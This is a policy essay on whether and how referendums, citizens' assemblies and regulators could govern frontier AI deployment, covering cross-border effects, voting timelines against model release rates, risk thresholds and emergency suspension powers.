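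Countries could keep their own electorates and still accept a duty to consult outsiders. Many European countries already have such a duty for large industrial projects. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government planning a nuclear plant that could harm its neighbors must study those effects and hear the neighbors' objections. Belarus built such a plant about 50 kilometers from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. In 2019 the treaty's members found that Belarus had not properly justified the site, but Belarus started the plant anyway in 2020. A similar duty for AI would at least force a government to publish its reasons, but it wouldn't let people in other countries block a deployment.

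In 2007, Goodin proposed compensation under international law as a fallback. This has worked when the cause of the damage was obvious. In the 1930s, Canada paid the United States $428,000 because fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. If hackers used an AI model to help them shut down a Nairobi hospital's computers, the hospital would find it much harder to prove which model they had used. Compensation also could not make up for a catastrophe that killed most of the people entitled to it.

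### People not yet born

A vote on a dangerous model also affects people who don't exist yet. Parents can vote with their children in mind, but Goodin doubts that this concern extends very far. Assuming that everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, he calculates that each person would have 256 descendants alive in 300 years. The correct figure for ten generations is 1,024, which strengthens his point. Nobody can feel a special responsibility for that many strangers, each of whom has about a thousand other ancestors from the same generation.

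Goodin suggests relying on law instead, perhaps with a Commissioner for the Future who could complain when a government breaks its duties to later generations. Wales has had such a commissioner since 2016, who can make recommendations but can't veto decisions. Hungary elected one with wider powers in 2008, then turned the office into a deputy ombudsman's post in 2012. Goodin thinks a majority acts undemocratically when it ignores or abolishes such protections, but the future people it harms can't vote against it.

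Arrhenius imagines guardian angels who vote on behalf of future people. According to Bowman's summary, he finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being. If trillions of people might live in the future, their angels could outvote everyone alive today. What an angel should want when the danger is extinction is also unclear, because philosophers disagree about whether someone who is never born has lost anything.

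Goodin's view that one electorate may not bind the next counts against a vote to publish a model's weights, because later voters could not undo the release. Later voters could lift a ban, although doing so wouldn't give patients back the years of medical progress they missed.

### When one country refuses

A country that votes against a technology may still suffer from it. Austrians rejected nuclear power in 1978, but in 1986 Austria received some of the heaviest Chernobyl fallout in western Europe. When the Czech Republic opened a nuclear plant at Temelín, about 50 kilometers from the border, more than 900,000 Austrians signed a petition in 2002 to block Czech entry into the EU unless the plant closed. The Austrian government did not veto Czech entry, and the plant is still running. But Austria did obtain a safety agreement, partly because the Czechs needed its consent to join.

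Suppose Danes vote to keep a powerful AI model out of their country. Criminals abroad could still use it to attack Danish banks, while the banks could not use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Denmark would also have little influence over the developer, which could do without such a small market. The EU has far more leverage, since few companies would give up about 450 million potential customers.

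The United States could slow the technology itself, because several of the leading developers are American. The usual objection is that China would catch up and then set the terms. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls this the main argument that American labs and officials use against binding regulation. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang point out that the race continues anyway, because Washington and Beijing each fear that slowing down first would give the other an advantage.

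They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory that takes its name from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter chases a hare only for fear that the others will. Here is a version with made-up numbers, in which a higher number is better for the country making the choice:

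| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A country should pause if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. At exactly two-thirds, pausing (4 × 2/3) and racing (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) are both worth about 2.7. Better information about the rival could therefore be enough to end the race.

But if racing while the rival pauses were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which trust alone doesn't help. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. A government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely may value the lead more, and would probably need the threat of penalties as well as trust.

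Voters can make their restraint conditional on what others do. In 2020, Coloradans voted to keep their state in an agreement to elect the US president by national popular vote. The agreement takes effect only when states with a majority of the electoral votes have joined. An AI measure could likewise ban models above a threshold only once China and the EU had adopted equivalent bans. The condition must be achievable, though. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 still isn't in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and some haven't.

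Each side would also need to verify that the other was complying. Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their systems. Landemore and Tang doubt that this would reassure a rival government, because the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves. They want a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of companies and governments. Such an assembly might be a more credible judge than a company's own auditor, but it would still need inspectors to find a secret training run.

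### Plans for a global assembly

The most detailed set of designs for an assembly like this is two years older. Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* (2024) came out alongside the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, produced it with the ISWE Foundation. Davies, one of the project's two coordinators, outlines its five designs in *OpenGovHub discussion*:

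- **Deliberative review:** regional panels meet before a global summit or scientific report and send delegates or comments to it.
- **Global assembly:** a core group chosen by lot from around the world deliberates, while communities organize their own assemblies alongside it.
- **Distributed dialogue:** partner organizations hold local discussions within a common framework, and a global report combines the results.
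- **Collective intelligence:** large numbers of people deliberate on digital platforms.
- **Commissioning body:** a group of experts pays existing assemblies to take up AI, for example by asking a climate assembly about its environmental effects.

As Davies describes them, all five would influence governments and companies without binding them. The second comes closest to giving everyone affected an equal chance of having a say. A core group of 100 people that matched the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. That is fair by head count, but the American government would have little reason to obey the group, and the Chinese members might not feel free to criticize their own government.

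Two years later, the report has led to a campaign but not yet to a global assembly on AI. The campaign, called the Citizens' Track on AI, wants citizens to deliberate as part of international AI governance, and Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. It launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and then published recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. These are cheaper and easier to start than a global assembly, but governments can also ignore them more easily.

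The UN forum gives the campaign somewhere to send its results. But *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) notes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. To pressure governments into joining a global process, Landemore would exclude those that refuse from joint safety research and favorable deals on chips. This might work on a small country, but is unlikely to work on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

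### Subjects that voters may not decide

Many countries also limit what their own citizens may put to a vote. These limits mainly protect minority rights, public budgets and treaties. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Where democracies like Switzerland draw the line on popular votes*, sees them as reflecting a fundamental tension within direct democracy.

Switzerland puts unusually few limits on what citizens can vote on. Parliament must reject a popular initiative that mixes unrelated subjects or violates peremptory international law, the rules that no state may set aside, such as the bans on torture, genocide and slavery. In 1996 it rejected an initiative that could have sent asylum seekers back to persecution. But it allowed a vote in 2009 on banning new minarets, although the government warned that a ban would conflict with freedom of religion. The ban passed with 57.5 percent of the vote. An initiative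 to release or prohibit an AI model would almost certainly meet the Swiss requirements.

American minorities rely more on judges, who usually step in after the vote. In 1994, Californians voted to deny undocumented immigrants public schooling and most health care, and a federal court blocked most of the measure. A law against publishing a model's weights could also end up in court, because a federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech. It is uncertain whether that reasoning covers weights, which are billions of numbers that no person wrote. California's constitution forbids initiatives that assign a duty or power to a named private company, so a measure there would have to cover a class of models and could not order OpenAI to withhold one.

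Italy and Denmark exclude tax and budget laws from referendums, so Danes could vote on a law that banned an AI model but not on one that taxed it. One reason for the exclusion is that people might vote for lower taxes one year and higher spending the next, and leave the government to find the money. The Swiss vote on taxes regularly and have kept their public debt low, so this danger may be exaggerated.

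Under the Venice Commission's code on referendums, voters should not decide on a text that conflicts with international law or with the Council of Europe's principles of democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Switzerland is less strict. In 2014, 50.3 percent of its voters backed immigration quotas that conflicted with the country's free movement treaty with the EU, and parliament then passed a much weaker law that preserved the treaty.

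An EU country that voted to ban a model the AI Act allows would probably face a conflict like Lithuania's over its promise to close its reactor, because the Act restricts the limits that member states can place on AI. EU members accepted such constraints in return for a say in the common rules. Kenya has no such arrangement with the United States, so it has no legal means of challenging an American vote to release a model.

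## Could a referendum or an assembly set the threshold for deployment?

A country that has settled who may vote on AI still has to hold the vote before the question goes out of date. Swiss campaigners have 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures for a popular initiative, according to the official ch.ch guide *How do you launch a popular initiative?* Parliament then has 30 months to recommend a yes or a no, and the government has another 10 months to hold the vote, under the laws collected in International IDEA's *When does voting take place once an initiative is qualified for ballot?* These limits add up to 58 months, and parliament can take another year if it is working on a related law of its own.

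One initiative that covers AI is already on this timetable. Internet-Initiative's *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «Zum Schutz der Grundrechte und der Demokratie im digitalen Raum»* (2026) would require online platforms, search engines and providers of AI-generated content to protect people's fundamental rights and to limit the manipulation of democratic decisions. It would not restrict the release of models. Its supporters have until September 3, 2027, to hand in their signatures. If every stage takes as long as the law allows, the Swiss would vote around the end of 2030.

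In California, campaigners have at most 180 days to collect signatures, and officials must verify them at least 131 days before the election (Ballotpedia, *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California*). The election schedule causes a bigger delay, because initiatives go to voters only in November of even-numbered years or at a special statewide election, according to the California Attorney General's summary of a proposal to allow more dates (*Initiative 25-0019A1*, 2025). Without a special election, a campaign that started in December 2026 would have to wait until November 7, 2028.

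Citizens' assemblies are faster but still take months. Using figures the OECD collected in 2020, Česnulaitytė counts six full assemblies, in Canada and Ireland, which averaged 90 members and met on about 19 days over 47 weeks. Citizens' juries met for about four days over five weeks, according to Chwalisz, and about half of all such processes took at least 12 weeks to prepare.

Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six in the first 265 days of 2026, an average of one every 19 days between them. These figures come from 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese report on the pace of releases. The table shows how many models the two companies would release during each procedure at that rate.

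| Procedure | Time needed | New flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss initiative that uses every deadline | 58 months | 93 |
| California initiative started in December 2026 | 23 months | 37 |
| Average assembly, with 12 weeks of preparation | 59 weeks | 22 |
| Average citizens' jury, with 12 weeks of preparation | 17 weeks | 6 |

Model releases have become more frequent, though the pace may change. Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new or updated models within three days in early September.

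Customers switch models almost as quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. If a model's use halved every six weeks, about 14 percent would remain at the end of an average jury, and about a tenth of 1 percent at the end of an average assembly. Vercel's customers are software teams, which probably switch sooner than most people, but even so, voters would often be deciding on a model that few people still used.

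A government could call a referendum much faster than campaigners can. But Swissinfo notes that the Council of Europe's code sets one month's notice as the "absolute minimum" for voters to form an opinion. A separate vote on each of those 14 models would also have required 14 trips to the polls in under nine months. The Swiss vote on at most four dates a year, so they would have faced about five models each time. They already rely more on parliament's advice when the ballot has many questions.

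A standing rule avoids this problem because it covers models that don't exist yet, but it can become outdated too. Under the Swiss Parliament's procedural law, an initiative must go to the voters exactly as written, although parliament may offer an alternative alongside it. Suppose the initiative limits computing power, and every year developers halve the amount they need for a given ability. After four years, a model just inside the limit would be as capable as one that would have needed 16 times the limit at the start.

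This is another reason for voters to decide only how much risk they accept, which may change slowly, and to let a regulator update the method for measuring that risk.

### Which parts of the job suit an assembly?

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog essay from August, suggests a similar division of labor for assemblies. It distinguishes four tasks:

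- stating what society values and how much risk it will bear
- diagnosing a technical incident
- choosing an emergency response
- reviewing afterward whether institutions acted legitimately.

Xiyue thinks assemblies suit the first and the last. Diagnosing an incident takes speed and specialist knowledge, and sharing the technical details with a large group could be dangerous. Officials must also respond quickly in an emergency, but an assembly could help set the limits of their powers in advance.

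An incident in June 2026 supports the essay on the two middle tasks. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. To comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company objected that the flaw was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 shared it.

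The Commerce Department lifted the controls, and access was back by July 1. The episode lasted at most 19 days, less time than many citizens' juries need to recruit their members.

The fourth task is harder than the essay suggests. An assembly could have met later to judge whether the government was right to act, but it would have had little evidence. The order gave no details of the security concern, and the government still hadn't explained it when it lifted the controls, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). The public account of the flaw comes mainly from Anthropic, which lost business because of the order. Sharing technical details also remains dangerous after the incident, especially if other models have the same flaw.

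A reviewing assembly would need a legal right to evidence and a way to handle secrets. It could follow US criminal courts, where a judge can approve a summary in place of classified documents. Whoever writes the summary would have a lot of influence over the assembly's verdict, so the writer should be independent of both the company and the agency that gave the order.

Some evidence need not be secret. Dai and colleagues point to the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines, in which officials investigate when a problem comes up more often than usual, as heart inflammation did after Covid-19 vaccination. Similar reports on AI models would give an assembly evidence besides statements from the company and the government. But the public can't report what a model does inside the company, and victims of a cyberattack may not know that the attacker used an AI model.

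The essay's claim that citizens can decide how much danger is acceptable is plausible but not yet well supported. Its example, the French climate convention, worked out how to reach an emissions target that the government had already chosen. This shows that citizens can propose ways to reach a goal and share the burden, but not that they can set an acceptable level of danger. The South Korean reactor panel came closer because its members weighed safety against cost and the electricity supply, but they didn't have to quantify the risk.

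### One chance in 10,000

Suppose voters decide that a company may deploy a model only if the chance that it causes a catastrophe is at most one in 10,000 a year.

That number means little without a definition of catastrophe. If a catastrophe means the death of everyone alive, the limit allows an average of about 820,000 deaths a year, compared with roughly 1.2 million on the world's roads. If it means an event that kills 10,000 people, the limit allows an average of one death a year. The limit may be far too lenient under the first definition and stricter than the rules for many ordinary products under the second.

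Three assessors might study a new model and estimate its yearly risk at 0.001 percent, 0.1 percent and 5 percent. Gaps of this size are realistic, since the worried experts and the skeptics who debated AI risk for eight weeks still disagreed by a factor of more than 150. With a limit of 0.01 percent, the model could be released under the lowest estimate, which is a tenth of the limit, but not under the median or the highest, which are 10 and 500 times the limit.

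The result therefore depends on how the regulator combines the estimates. The table also includes the ordinary average and the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of three estimates or the fifth root of the product of five. The last column shows the results if the company adds two assessors who both estimate 0.001 percent.

| Rule | Three assessors | Five assessors |
|---|---|---|
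| Lowest estimate | 0.001%: release | 0.001%: release |
| Median | 0.1%: no release | 0.001%: release |
| Geometric mean | 0.079%: no release | 0.014%: no release |
| Average | 1.7%: no release | 1.0%: no release |
| Highest estimate | 5%: no release | 5%: no release |

A company can get around a limit on the median estimate by choosing enough of the assessors. If the limit applies to the average instead, one very worried assessor can block almost anything. If 99 assessors estimated zero risk and one estimated 5 percent, the average would be 0.05 percent, five times the limit.

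The median estimate is probably the best rule for a model that the company will run on its own machines, as long as someone other than the company picks the assessors. A single extreme estimate has little effect on the median, and officials can suspend the model if the estimates turn out to be too low. Nobody can reverse the publication of weights, so there is a good case for requiring every assessor to find that risk acceptable, although one stubborn assessor could then block every publication.

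Voters also need to know whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them together. 新智元 counts at least 28 flagship models from ten Chinese developers in the same 265 days. Adding those from Anthropic and OpenAI brings the total to at least 42, or about 58 a year. If each carried a separate risk of 0.01 percent a year, their combined risk would be almost 0.6 percent, and it would grow as new models were added if the older ones stayed in use. A limit on the total would be closer to what voters care about, but someone would have to divide it among companies, and the first to apply might use it up.

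As with nuclear reactors, a few safe years would not show which assessor was right. Even if the true risk were 5 percent a year, there would be about a 60 percent chance of ten years without a catastrophe. The law should therefore set the rule for combining estimates before anyone makes them, so that no one can choose a rule to get the answer they want.

### Five ways to divide the decision

Voters, an assembly and a regulator could share the work in at least five ways.

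| Design | Who acts | Trigger | What people can reverse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on each release | Voters | A company wants to deploy a model above the threshold | Access to a hosted model | Too slow, and voters can't see secret test results |
| Vote on a standing threshold | Voters set the limit and a regulator applies it | A model reaches the limit | The limit, by another vote, and hosted access | The measure goes out of date |
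| Assembly that advises a regulator | The regulator, after hearing the assembly | A fixed date or a request from the regulator | The rule, at any time, and hosted access | The regulator can ignore the advice |
| Assembly followed by a referendum | The assembly drafts and voters decide | A fixed date or a decision by the legislature | The rule, by another vote, and hosted access | Takes about a year and a half |
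| Emergency action followed by a vote | The government, then voters | Signs of serious danger | The emergency measure | The vote comes after most of the effects |

No design lets people take back weights that a company has already published, which is the best argument for keeping a vote on individual releases when a company plans to publish the weights. A company that wanted to publish a dangerous model could keep selling access to it while voters decided, so the public would keep most of its benefits. But the wait would achieve little if a foreign developer had already published an equally capable model.

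Voters would still need to know what they were approving. Suppose a test finds that a model can help someone make a virus more contagious. Publishing the details could help people who want to make such a virus, but if the government withholds them, voters have to take its word about the danger. A standing threshold largely avoids this problem, because voters approve a public limit and the regulator can keep the contents of the tests secret. Voters still have to trust the regulator to apply the limit honestly, but outside inspectors with access to the results could check whether it does.

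Under any design that covers only releases, a company that lost a referendum could keep using the forbidden model internally to build the next one. 新智元 cites a report in which Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development Claude could lead on its own rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. A government can restrict a model's use inside a company, as the June order did when it also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models.

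A standing rule should therefore count internal use as deployment but allow the company to test the model in isolation, because nobody could estimate the model's risk without testing it. The company would have to notify the regulator before putting the model to work, and inspectors would need access to the company's computer logs to check that it had done so.

Voters can also make a standing threshold too hard to update. A successful Swiss initiative changes the constitution, so any later amendment needs another national vote. California's legislature can't amend an initiative law without voters' approval, unless the initiative allows it. A limit on computing power set this way could become useless long before anyone changed it.

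To prevent this, the initiative could let the regulator lower the computing limit, or add tests for dangerous abilities, whenever smaller models became dangerous. Raising the limit would need a stronger safeguard, such as a vote in the legislature, because industry could otherwise pressure the regulator into raising it until no model was covered.

An assembly that advises a regulator makes the threshold easier to update. This would fit best in the European Union, where the assembly could propose common criteria for acceptable risk to replace the companies' own. The AI Office could adopt the assembly's criteria without waiting for a vote in every country. But a regulator can easily ignore advice. The political scientist Robin Gut is skeptical of advisory referendums because, he told Swissinfo, politicians can dismiss a result they dislike and treat one they like as backing for an existing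 plan. A law could require the regulator to adopt the assembly's advice unless it published its reasons for refusing within, say, three months.

When a referendum follows the assembly, voters have the last word and the regulator can't quietly drop the proposal. Gut points to Ireland as a good example. The whole process would take almost 18 months, with 12 weeks of preparation, 47 weeks of meetings and the four months' notice that Swiss law requires for a vote. That is too slow for a decision about any single model but reasonable for a rule that will last several years.

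The assembly could spend part of that time testing how ordinary people understand different versions of the question. It should also decide which issues need separate questions. Gut criticizes a 2026 referendum in Bangladesh that put a package of reforms into one question, since nobody could tell which parts voters supported. An AI ballot could have separate questions on the limit on risk and on publishing weights, because many people might want a stricter rule for publishing weights.

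### Acting first and voting later

Switzerland used the last design during an emergency. When Covid-19 arrived in February 2020, existing law didn't cover all the measures the government wanted, so it relied on temporary emergency powers. Parliament replaced these with the Covid-19 Act in September 2020 and declared the act urgent, which brought it into force immediately, according to the Swiss government's *COVID-19 Act*. Opponents then gathered enough signatures to force a referendum.

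Under the constitution of the Swiss Confederation (1999), a majority of all the members of each chamber must agree that such a law is urgent, and the law must have an end date. If citizens demand a vote, the law lapses one year after parliament passed it unless voters have approved it by then. Parliament may not renew an urgent law that voters have rejected. The Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on Political Rights* also allows the government to shorten the usual four months' notice for the vote.

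Parliament kept changing the Covid-19 Act, and opponents forced two more votes.

| Date | What voters approved | Yes vote | Turnout | Cantons against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 13, 2021 | The original act | 60.2% | about 60% | 8 of 26 |
| November 28, 2021 | Changes from March 2021, including the Covid certificate | 62.0% | 65.7% | 2 of 26 |
| June 18, 2023 | Keeping some powers until mid-2024 | 61.9% | 42.5% | 3 of 26 |

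Le News' *Swiss vote in favour of Covid laws and tougher anti-terror policing* (2021) gives the first result, and the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Popular votes* gives the second. The second campaign was the angriest, because by then people could not eat in a restaurant without the certificate, which showed that the holder had been vaccinated, infected or tested. Turnout was the fourth-highest in Swiss history. The third vote attracted much less interest because none of the restrictions was still in force.

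These votes could still change the law, even though they came six to nine months after parliament had acted. A no in June 2021 would have ended the original act that September. A no in 2023 would have ended the remaining powers in mid-December, according to the Swiss government's *COVID-19 Act* page on that vote. In Swissinfo's *Why the Swiss have voted three times on the Covid-19 law*, the political scientist Giada Gianola says she thinks the yes votes strengthened the legitimacy of the measures and gave angry citizens a way to act within the system, but that a no would have made the government's work very difficult in the middle of a global crisis.

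The three majorities don't prove that voters liked every restriction. The original act also provided payments for workers on reduced hours and for struggling businesses. The March 2021 changes extended financial help to people who had received little or none, according to the Swiss government's *Amendment of 19 March 2021 to the COVID-19 Act*. Someone who disliked the certificate might have voted yes to keep the payments. An emergency AI law that combined a power to suspend models with payments to affected businesses would create the same problem.

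A vote on the government's emergency powers over AI would make more sense than a vote on each use of them. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended within 19 days, so a referendum on it would have come much too late. A law could let a regulator suspend a model for up to 90 days and require the regulator to give its reasons to a court. The law would lapse after a year unless voters approved it, and by then they could see how the regulator had used the power.

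Not every place with referendums gives voters this check. Californians can't use a referendum to challenge a law that the legislature passes as urgent, according to the California Association of Realtors' *Ballot Basics*. They would instead have to start an initiative and wait for the next November election in an even-numbered year.

Acting first also works much better for stopping a model than for releasing one. If a government suspends a hosted model by mistake, customers lose some weeks of use and the company can restore access, as Anthropic did. But a later no vote can't undo the release of a model's weights if a government has rushed out permission to publish them, perhaps to help hospitals defend themselves against a cyberattack. Emergency powers should therefore cover only suspensions and temporary access to hosted models. Temporary access could still give hospitals the defensive help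 they needed.

### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

Voters can put an end date into an initiative. *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «Nein zum F-35»* (Association citoyen.ne.s NON aux F-35, 2026), for example, would forbid Switzerland to buy F-35 fighter jets until January 1, 2040. A threshold on AI models would need a much shorter term than the fourteen years that are reasonable for an aircraft an air force may fly for decades.

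With a much shorter term, the rule may expire before voters can renew it. A new Swiss initiative can take 58 months, so supporters of a two-year limit would have to start collecting signatures for its renewal almost three years before the first vote on it. The law should therefore schedule its own renewal vote and specify what happens if that vote is late, perhaps by letting the legislature extend the limit once, for no more than a year. The number of extensions matters because a temporary rule can be extended repeatedly, as with the Swiss moratorium on modified crops, which is now on its fifth extension.

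An expiry date on a limit suits people who worry that exaggerated fears will block useful models for years, because companies may deploy whatever they like once the limit ends. People who worry more about a catastrophe are better served by an expiry date on the permission to deploy, since companies have to stop when it runs out. For a hosted model, a permission that expires after a year would make the company show regularly that the model was still safe. But hospitals and other customers would need enough notice to switch to another system.

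A compulsory review before each renewal vote would give voters some evidence about how the rule had worked. An assembly could do this review only if the rule lasted long enough. An average assembly plus the notice period for a vote takes almost 18 months, so under a two-year rule the organizers would have to start about six months after the first vote, when there would be little to review. A four-year rule would give them two and a half years of experience to review. If voters wanted a shorter term, a citizens' jury could do a smaller review in about four months.

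Reviewers should check whether the threshold was too strict or too lax. They could ask how many models it had held back, whether similar models abroad had caused harm, and whether any model below the threshold had turned out to be dangerous. The regulator would have to collect this information from the start, since companies might not keep it otherwise.

Four years is a long time in AI, so some events should trigger an earlier review, such as a serious incident or a tenfold change in the assessors' median estimate for similar models. The law should name these triggers in advance so that a government can't call a review only when it expects a favorable result. But frequent renewal votes would give AI companies more chances to outspend their opponents.

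### What the ballot paper could ask

Steven Boykey Sidley, the columnist who wants a referendum on AI, could not say what it should ask. It could ask, "Should the law allow companies to deploy an AI model only if at least two of three independent assessors put its chance of causing a catastrophe at no more than one in 10,000 a year?"

That question is short enough to debate, but it leaves most of the difficult choices to the law behind it. The law would have to settle at least these points before the vote:

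- how many deaths, or what other harm, count as a catastrophe
- which models need an assessment, and who may change that test
- who chooses the assessors, perhaps by lot from a public list
- whether the limit covers each model or all models together
- whether companies may use a model internally before it passes
- whether publishing weights needs the agreement of all three assessors
- when the law expires and who can extend it.

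Even a careful law could surprise the people who voted for it. A limit of one chance in 10,000 may sound lenient to someone who thinks AI is fairly safe. But if two of the three assessors are as worried as many AI researchers are, the rule could forbid nearly every frontier model, including those that people already use. Before the vote, the government could have assessors apply the proposed rule to ten existing models and publish the results, so that voters would know whether it would ban models they use now or only restrict a few future ones.
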